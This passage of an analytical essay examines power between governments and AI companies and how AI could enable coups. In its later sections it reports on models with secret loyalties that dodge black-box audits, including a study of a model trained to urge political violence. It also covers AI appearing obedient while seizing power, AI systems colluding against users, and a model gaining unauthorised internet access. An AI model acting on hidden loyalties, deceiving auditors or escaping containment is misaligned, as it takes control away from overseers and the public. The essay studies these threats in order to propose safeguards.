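These drawbacks have not stopped China from producing the best open-weight models. DeepSeek's success came after the campaign against Ma, and it relied mostly on engineers educated in China. The Cairo Review describes a gradual danger, in which state control becomes heavy enough to discourage new companies and experiments. If that is right, the damage may not show for years.

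### Families that own both sides

In the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the national security adviser and the president's brother. He also chairs G42, the company in charge of the planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and MGX, a state-backed fund that has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman leads the government and chairs both the state's Public Investment Fund and Humain, the AI company the fund owns.

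A public dispute between the UAE and G42, like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic, is hard to imagine because Sheikh Tahnoon is both a government official and G42's chairman. A serious conflict would more likely be between members of the ruling family, and the winner would control both the government and the companies.

Rich people outside the ruler's inner circle have much less protection. In November 2017 the Saudi authorities detained hundreds of princes, ministers and businessmen, many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh, and accused them of corruption. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, the country's best-known investor, went free after almost three months and a secret settlement. The government said it had recovered more than $100 billion in money and property. The crown prince gained both wealth and obedience, as the French king had with the Templars, but he kept most of the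 businesses running.

The Gulf rulers are weaker abroad because their data centres need American chips and the US government decides who may buy them. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met security and reporting rules. Each company's full allotment would equal roughly 80,000 H100s, about 7% of the computing power Anthropic was using a month later.

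Gulf rulers gain some influence by investing. In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a leaked message that the company would seek Gulf investment because it was hard to stay at the front of the field without it, even though the investment would probably enrich dictators. But MGX could not use its shares to control Anthropic, because the trust and the founders hold the decisive votes.

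A ruling family can also invest in the businesses of officials whose permission it needs. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had signed a deal four days before Trump's 2025 inauguration to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. That May, the Trump administration agreed to let the UAE buy far more chips than President Biden had allowed. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and there are other explanations for the chip agreement, since Nvidia wanted the sales and the UAE had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

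### States without a frontier company

The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how little say foreign customers have. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied even to the company's foreign employees, and the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards of one of the two models before its release, but the statement mentions no exception for allies.

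A hospital in Lyon or a ministry in Nairobi could switch to a competitor's model, but the nearest equivalents came from other American companies, which the US government could restrict in the same way. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, called the order a reversal. Less than a year earlier, the Trump administration had started a programme to persuade other countries to adopt American AI. The Cairo Review predicts that such orders will make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad, because the US government cannot switch off a downloaded copy.

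A state without an AI company can still set conditions for selling in its market. In *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial*, the law professor Anu Bradford argues that companies must ultimately obey a country's rules or leave. She thinks governments have enough power over technology companies but are often unwilling to use it. Italy used it in March 2023, when its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it within a month, after adding privacy notices and an age check.

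Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about the most capable models, test them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue. At Anthropic's May revenue rate, the largest fine would be about $1.4 billion a year. That is enough to change a company's behaviour, but probably not enough to make it leave a market of 450 million people.

A state has less leverage over a company when its market is small or when its rules affect only a minor part of the company's business. In 2023 Canada passed a law to make large platforms pay for news, and Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram there. Meta lost little because most users stayed.

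The owner's home government may also step in. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services that fell mainly on American companies. The companies had complained about the tax for years without success, but the threat of US tariffs made Canada drop it two days after the talks broke off.

Foreign governments gain no leverage by threatening to restrict access to their markets when a company already wants to sell there and its own government forbids it. The European Union could have fined Anthropic during the 18 days of the June order, but the fine would not have restored access to either model, because Anthropic's executives could go to prison for violating American export controls.

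### Sites and energy

Countries with spare electricity can ask for something in return before a company builds a data centre, such as investment in the grid or computing time for local universities. The economist Raymond Vernon argued in 1971, in his account of the "obsolescing bargain", that a host country's position improves after a foreign company builds a mine or an oil field, because the company cannot take it away. The government can then raise taxes or demand a share.

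A data centre fits the theory less well than an oil field does. The building and its power supply stay, but the chips lose much of their value within several years, and a host country that mistreated the owner might get no new ones. The US government could also refuse to license replacements. The host country's best opportunity to pressure the owner is therefore in the first few years after construction, but taking it would put the next investment at risk.

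### Can Europe own its computing power?

European governments are trying to depend less on foreign owners. JUPITER, a public supercomputer that opened in Germany in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Its computing power is roughly 0.5% of what Google held at the end of that year. The European Commission has proposed up to five much larger sites, which it calls AI gigafactories, each with around 100,000 advanced chips.

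If the EU built all five gigafactories with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, they would have the computing power of about 1.15 million H100s, close to what Anthropic alone was using in December 2025. The leading developers are growing so fast that the gigafactories would probably be too small to put Europe at the front by the time they opened. They could still run a good model for hospitals, tax offices and armies during a dispute.

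France also has Mistral, a private developer that releases many of its models with open weights and is building its own data centre near Paris. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. France could give legal orders to Mistral but not to Anthropic, although Mistral's best models are less capable than the best American ones.

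These projects reduce replacement time more than they reduce dependence. A ministry running an open-weight model on its own machines would have kept working through the June order. But it would still need Nvidia's chips to expand and new open-weight models to keep up. If the ministry chose a Chinese model, Beijing could stop the developer from publishing the next one, and hidden flaws in the current one would be hard to find.

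Europe could also withhold ASML's chipmaking machines, but this would hurt the United States slowly because existing factories and data centres would keep running. Losing American cloud services, by contrast, could hurt Europe within hours. The threat would therefore be more useful to Europe in a long dispute than in an emergency.

### Which conclusions depend on American institutions?

In China, too, stopping a company is easier than getting good work out of it. Officials halted Ant's share sale in a day but could not make DeepSeek's training work on Huawei's chips. The time needed to replace a supplier matters everywhere, but more so in a small country, where there may be no second supplier.

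Anthropic's ability to refuse the Pentagon and still prosper is much more specific to the United States. A judge suspended most of the punishment within a month, private investors were free to ignore the defence secretary, and the Constitution protects the company's right to criticise him. Chinese companies can sue officials, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, and neither Ma nor Manus's founders are known to have tried to sue. In Europe, courts can protect a company for years. In 2022, Intel persuaded judges to cancel a €1.06 billion competition fine that the European Commission had imposed in 2009, although the Commission imposed a smaller one in 2023.

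Elections also give American owners a reason to wait out a president they dislike. They can hope for a new one within four years and spend money on the campaign. Xi has led China since 2012, and the country abolished presidential term limits in 2018, so a Chinese owner has good reason to settle disputes with the government early.

Chinese companies still have some influence on the law. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed making AI developers guarantee the accuracy of their training data, which would have been almost impossible. After comments from companies and academics, the final rules in July required only effective measures to improve accuracy. Outsiders probably underestimate how often companies persuade officials privately, because this leaves less evidence than an American super PAC does.

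## Could advanced AI free either side from needing the other?

Governments and AI companies both depend on people who can refuse to work for them. AI that did the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would reduce this dependence, and might let a very small group take control of a state. No AI can replace an army or a civil service yet. Even if one could, the state and the companies might still need each other, since a president's robot soldiers would probably run on a company's models.

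### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people could use AI to take over even an established democracy. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. According to the study, many researchers and industry leaders think such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

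One danger is an AI workforce that obeys a single leader. Human employees have their own consciences and ambitions, but whoever trains an AI system can influence whom it obeys, and its copies will behave in much the same way. A leader might want such a workforce for ordinary reasons, without planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis, and the head of state insists that they obey their commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out illegal orders.

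An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its user while working for someone else. A company head who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI could tell it to build a secret loyalty to him into the next model. Each model could then pass that loyalty on to its successor, until the army bought a system that had it. The army might test the system carefully and still find nothing, because the system would be trying to pass the tests.

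The third danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to AI much better than everyone else's. This would be a danger even without any AI in the army. Rising costs could reduce the number of frontier developers, and a government could merge those that remain into one national project. Within a company, executives might keep a dangerous model to themselves on security grounds. They could use it to hack military systems, plan a political campaign or hide loyalties that weaker models could not detect.

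Some routes to power suit a company head better, and others a head of state or a general.

| Route | Who it favours | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Robot soldiers that openly obey one person | Head of state or general | An army that uses many autonomous weapons |
| Robot soldiers with a secret loyalty | Company head | An army that buys systems built with the company's AI |
| Hacking an automated army | Anyone with far better hacking AI | Many weapons with the same flaws |
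| Secretly building a new force | Company head, or an official who controls military purchases | Robots, factories and a large lead in technology |
| Gradually removing legal limits | Head of state | AI that does the work of officials |

The last of these routes needs the least new technology. Governments often lack the staff to enforce all their laws, and cheap AI could let a president enforce them strictly against his opponents. He could also replace officials who might refuse improper orders, including those who run elections. Forethought also describes a conventional military coup aided by AI, in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser and the plotters hack it so that it tells everyone the coup already has broad support.

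### Losing the power to refuse

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought, and a few battalions were sometimes enough if other units did not intervene. But those battalions had to agree to take part. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

A machine that obeyed only one person would remove this protection, whether that person ran a country or a company. Wallenstein's officers deserted him, and hardly any soldiers joined Prigozhin's mutiny, but robot soldiers built to obey one person would not change sides. Arendt wrote that even a tyrant needs helpers, but she allowed for this exception. Strikes would also do less harm to a ruler whose AI kept the economy running, and he could replace the people who had helped him take power.

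However, a leader who no longer needs soldiers may depend more on a supplier. If a company's models controlled the army, the president would have to trust that company's engineers, or whatever AI had replaced them. A company head whose AI was secretly loyal to him would need the state too, because his plan would work only if the army bought systems built with that AI. Either leader could avoid this dependence by controlling both the models and the weapons. Forethought worries about a single national AI project for this reason, since it would put the best models, the army and the expertise needed to check them under the same few people.

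### Can auditors find a secret loyalty?

Researchers have already built simple models with secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of an open-weight model to favour one politician. If a user expressed extreme views that could help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even through violence. It did so in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger the loyalty. It did so in at most one in 100 conversations about a different politician, and otherwise behaved like an ordinary assistant.

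Lamerton and Roger then tested whether auditors could discover the loyalty by talking to the model, without seeing its weights or training data. Five questioning methods found nothing when the auditors did not know which politician the model favoured. Even when the auditors knew the name, no method succeeded in more than 17% of attempts. Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model read samples of the data and could pick out suspicious conversations even when they were a small share of it, although it made more mistakes as that share shrank.

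These were small models, and a model that could carry out a coup would have to act on its secret loyalty in far more situations, which might make the loyalty easier to notice. But a company head could keep auditors away from the training data. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, mentions a frontier model already in public use that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. Somebody noticed this, which is mildly reassuring, but a carefully hidden loyalty would be harder to find.

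### How a short lead could grow

Frontier AI companies are close rivals, which makes it hard for any of them to overpower a state. In 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argued in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that this could change quickly once AI greatly speeds up AI research. A company a few months ahead at that point might soon have AI so much better that no rival AI, army or police force could defend against it. She warned that people might then have to rely entirely on that company's AI, such as Claude, to protect them from the same AI.

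An example with invented numbers shows why. Company A is three months ahead of company B, and both are progressing at normal speed. A then develops AI that makes its research ten times faster. B needs three more months to develop the same AI, and in that time A makes 30 months of normal progress.

| Speed of A's research | A's lead in calendar time | A's lead in normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 months | 3 months |
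| Ten times normal | 3 months | 30 months |

B is still three calendar months behind A, but the gap between their models is ten times as large. As a rough guide, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given AI ability falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a lead of three months of progress would let A do the same work for about half of B's cost, while a lead of 30 months of progress would let A do it for about 1/600 of B's cost. Governments would also have less time to react. If officials took three weeks to decide what to do, A would make almost seven months of normal progress in that time.

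The example probably exaggerates the speed-up, because some experiments take time however clever the researcher is. Suppose a fifth of A's research time goes to training runs that AI cannot shorten, and AI does the rest ten times faster. The work would then take 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10 = 0.28 of the original time, so research would be about 3.6 times faster. A's lead would grow to 11 months instead of 30. That is still a large lead, but B and the government would have a better chance of catching up.

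AI already does some of this research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Tasks the agents cannot do still hold up the rest of the work, so these figures don't measure how much faster the company's research has become. But Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is worried about the acceleration and wants companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules.

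### What stands in the way

Even a company with advanced AI would need weapons and industrial equipment to fight an army. Building chip factories and getting power equipment takes years, and police can visit the construction sites. Forethought imagines robots building weapons quickly and in secret, but someone would first have to build those robots and the factories that make them. The delay matters much less if the company uses hacking or secret loyalties to take control of weapons the state already has.

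A data centre, which thousands of people can see, is also harder to keep secret than a change in whom a model obeys. Hardly anyone can see such a change, and fewer employees would be in a position to notice it as AI took over their work. The US government's voluntary testing agreements make it harder to conceal what a new product can do, but a model used only inside a company may never reach the testers.

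A plotter would also face many opponents. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income and no country earns more than a quarter. In a comment on Simon Lermen's essay *on owning galaxies* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander argued that a company head could seize power only if his AI could withstand every other company and country combined. Cotra argues that a fast enough lead might make this possible, so the two disagree mainly about how fast AI research will become.

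Alexander thinks the plotter's own staff would be another obstacle. In his hypothetical example, OpenAI's Sam Altman would have to replace the alignment team, which trains models to behave as the company intends, with people who were both highly skilled and personally loyal. The new team would then have to alter every important model, probably over months, without anyone telling the government. Several members of OpenAI's alignment teams have already left, criticised Altman and founded competitors, which suggests he could not count on such obedience.

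Another commenter replied that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to key positions, and that employees would probably go along with a plot if Altman gave them a plausible way to deny it. This is a fair warning, but Stalin could kill his critics, and an unhappy engineer in California can talk to a journalist without facing that threat. Alexander's argument is strong as long as people do most of the alignment work, but it would be much weaker if AI did that work and the chief executive could give the AI orders in private.

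Companies also depend on the state for electricity, permits and legal protection. The June 2026 order to Anthropic took effect within hours, so officials could stop a suspicious project quickly if they knew about it. Stopping it would be harder if the project's AI had already entered government systems. A government that relied on the company for cyber defence might not be able to disconnect the company's systems safely.

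A head of state faces fewer of these obstacles. He can order weapons publicly, and he has a lawful basis for commanding soldiers, human or machine. Judges and legislators can still oppose him, and suppliers can refuse to build what he wants, but he does not need to hide a project from the police or have a huge technical lead before he begins. For now, a leader abusing the powers of the state seems a more realistic danger than a company defeating the state.

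### Owners who may not control their AI

All these plans assume the AI would do what its owner wanted. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to Mills, many employees no longer think the strongest models can be released safely, though some believe the problem is fixable and others want training to stop. Most outsiders cannot check these accounts, but people who work with the models have reason to take their risks seriously.

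OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training no longer has live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The incident shows that OpenAI could still stop its systems, but that its earlier barriers had not worked as intended.

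An owner who knew his AI was unreliable would have good reason not to start a coup with it, but poor control does not make the world safer. The danger is greater if the AI only seems obedient. Forethought points out that a coup using such an AI might succeed at first, only for the AI to take power from the person who ordered it.

Strong unreleased models also make the gap between companies harder to measure. A government that compares only the products on sale may conclude that no company has a dangerous lead, even if the largest gap is between unreleased models.

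### Why rulers respect property

An owner's wealth would be worth little if a state or an AI could take it. Economists have long asked why governments, which have the force to seize rich people's property, often leave it alone. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) studied England, where kings had repeatedly broken promises to their lenders. In 1604–5 the Crown took a forced loan of £111,891, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 in December 1609.

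A ruler who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay, but it is weaker when he needs money urgently. Suppose lenders are worth 10 units a year to a king, who could instead seize 60 units from them once. If he values each year at 90% of the one before, their future help is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100 units, so he leaves them alone. In a war he may not survive, he might value each year at only 80% of the one before. Their help would then be worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50 units, and he would gain by seizing the 60.

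A substitute has a similar effect. If the king finds other lenders and the original ones become worth only 4 units a year, their help is worth 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 units even in peacetime. North and Weingast use this reasoning to explain why Edward I seized the wealth of England's Jews and Philip IV seized the Templars' property once other lenders were available.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements, and Parliament represented people with wealth to protect. Judges also became more independent. Lenders were now willing to trust the government, and its borrowing grew more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697. North and Weingast conclude that a ruler's promises are more credible when others can stop him from breaking them.

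Other economists doubt that the new rules had such a large effect. Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, contrasts this account with the economist Friedrich Hayek's view that the reforms largely summed up changes that had already happened. England was also at war with France for most of those nine years, so it needed to borrow more. In both accounts the Crown had become less able to rule alone, but they differ on whether the written rules caused this.

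### Which protections would AI weaken?

Engineers have been an AI owner's best protection against seizure, because they can leave with knowledge that the government needs. If AI did their research, they could no longer take that knowledge away. A government that seized the company might then get a system that kept improving under government control. An owner could try to prevent this by training the system to work only for him, but that would give the government a strong reason to act before he finished.

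Governments' need to borrow might also protect owners less. A government that ran a highly automated economy could raise money directly from the machines, so it would have less reason to keep lenders happy. It would first have to pay for those machines, though, and the cost of building data centres suggests that governments would still need private money for years. Owners' threat to leave would weaken for data centres and power stations already built, since these can't be moved abroad, but investors could still build the next ones elsewhere.

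Ordinary people could lose more protection than AI owners would. Forethought compares an economy based on AI to an oil-rich country, whose government can fund itself from oil revenue and may give its citizens less attention. If a few companies paid nearly all the tax, a government would have a financial reason to protect them but much less reason to care whether everyone else prospered.

Governments with advanced AI would probably still have some reasons to respect property. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that even very capable AI could not plan a whole economy well without markets. People often cannot explain what they want or what they know about their work until they have to choose between products at different prices. If this is right, a government that seized everything would lose useful information as well as investors. But it could still seize a few AI companies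 and leave other markets alone.

### Would anyone own a galaxy?

Some writers think today's AI shares could eventually be worth planets or even galaxies if AI-driven growth makes it possible to settle space. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set out the economic argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). At present, production needs both machines and workers. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so owners earn less on each machine as they buy more, while wages rise. If robots could do all the work, extra robots would stay useful, and almost all income would go to their owners. Those who were richest when this happened, or their heirs, would eventually own nearly everything unless governments taxed wealth heavily.

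Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In America it is 0.42 for incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. But many poorer families own little except a house, while the rich own most company shares, so Trammell and Patel think it could reach about 0.95. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

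Goldstein and Salib doubt that early fortunes last. Rockefeller and Carnegie once dominated oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor US Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moved resources to people who could use them better, inventors found substitutes, and the government broke up Standard Oil. Trammell and Patel would reply that new entrepreneurs often took the old owners' place. If those entrepreneurs were AI systems that rich people owned and passed to their children, new companies would make the same families richer. Rockefeller's example is therefore less comforting in a fully automated economy, although a government that remained stronger than the owners could still tax their companies or break them up.

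The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel assume everyone will respect property claims of any size forever. Lermen thinks this is very unlikely because property rights always depend on someone's force, and AI far more capable than people would replace the powers that enforce them now. A chief executive backed by such AI would not resign because the board showed him a document. If the AI served nobody, it would have even less reason to honour the document, and could probably trick owners into signing their property away.

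Alexander agrees that nobody would keep anything if AI pursued its own aims against people's interests. But he thinks AI might continue to follow a published specification that tells it to serve users and obey the law. Officials and shareholders would have an interest in preserving the system that made them rich, and events might move too fast for anyone to organise a revolution. He presents this as one possibility among many. It seems a reasonable account of the first few years, when existing institutions would still be working, but it is little help in predicting who would own a galaxy.

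AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) discusses another reason for hope, that property rights give different parties a stable way to coordinate. Countries often respect each other's borders because they would lose more by fighting, and AI systems might respect property for the same reason. Lermen answers that AI systems could agree to respect each other's property without including people in the agreement, just as humans ignore dogs' territorial marks when they divide up land. So people would need something the AI systems wanted, or the power to enforce their own claims.

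These writers disagree more about who would control force than about economics. An owner can rely on the courts only while the police obey court orders. A president with an obedient army of machines could take the owner's shares, which the owner would hardly need if he controlled the army himself.

### Would several suppliers help?

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent developers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems would not affect the whole army and the different systems could monitor one another. But buying from three companies would give little protection if all three used the same developer's AI to design their weapons. Cotra adds that AI systems trained in similar ways might develop similar faults, or even cooperate against the people who use them.

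Close competition also makes companies hurry. A developer with a year's lead could spend six months on safety and still be first, while one with a two-week lead could not. Keeping several companies evenly matched may therefore lower the risk of a coup but raise the risk that one of them loses control of its AI.

### Access to internal models

Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. In the earlier example, if B could buy A's research AI on the day A began using it, both companies would speed up. A's lead would stay at three months of normal progress instead of growing to 30. B would still need enough computing power to make full use of the model.

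If the employees in Mills's report are right, this proposal would force companies to sell models that may be too dangerous to release. Keeping them internal is not safe either, as Anthropic pointed out in its response to that report. Forethought suggests letting a limited number of outsiders use the most dangerous abilities under supervision. For example, defenders of important computer systems would get hacking AI before the public does, and auditors and legislators from different parties could check what a company's models can do.

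Auditors would also need the training data and the code, since Lamerton and Roger found that questioning a model was not enough. Governments could misuse audits, however. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on secret loyalties and other hidden changes to AI, argues for independent oversight of the AI that governments buy, but warns that tests for political bias involve judgement and easily become political. A president could use such a test to remove a supplier he disliked. Checking for a planted loyalty to a particular person is narrower and might be harder to abuse.

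### AI that obeys the law

Cotra also wants companies to train AI to obey the law instead of the company, with controls that stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. A robot soldier that refused an illegal order would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide. But unlike a human soldier, it might have to judge a constitutional crisis using only the information its commander chose to give it.

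An AI system told only to "follow the law" could find even ordinary legal questions difficult. In autumn 2026, it would have had to work out which contracts each of the two Anthropic rulings covered. A president with enough support could also change the law, and some preparations for a coup might already be legal. Forethought therefore proposes more specific rules, such as forbidding AI to help anyone build a secret loyalty into an AI system, and perhaps forbidding autonomous weapons to fire on the country's own citizens.

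The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government might resist this safeguard. The D.C. Circuit allowed the Pentagon to exclude the company partly because Anthropic had trained Claude to decline certain tasks. If that ruling stands, a supplier whose model refused orders it judged illegal could also be excluded. Legislators could prevent this by requiring every military supplier to build in such refusals.

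### Dividing authority

No rule inside a model would help if one person could retrain it. Forethought recommends that different teams control different stages of development and that several people review the code. Developers could also store a digital fingerprint, a short string computed from the model's weights, in several places. Any later change to the weights would change the fingerprint, so a comparison would reveal tampering after training, but not a loyalty that was there from the start.

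Armies could divide authority in similar ways, by letting each officer command only a small group of autonomous weapons or by requiring several officials to approve a large operation. Forethought also suggests an off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation. These measures would slow an army down, so commanders would be tempted to drop them in a war. That is also when a leader might find it easiest to claim emergency powers.

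A leader who wanted to seize power would try to remove the safeguards first. North and Weingast's argument suggests that these safeguards would last longer if other powerful people had both a reason and the means to defend them. A company's promise to supervise itself is weaker than a rule that its customers, competitors and legislators can all enforce. Forethought hopes that even ambitious leaders will support such rules while none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. Leaders would have less reason to support them as soon as one company or government pulled far ahead.
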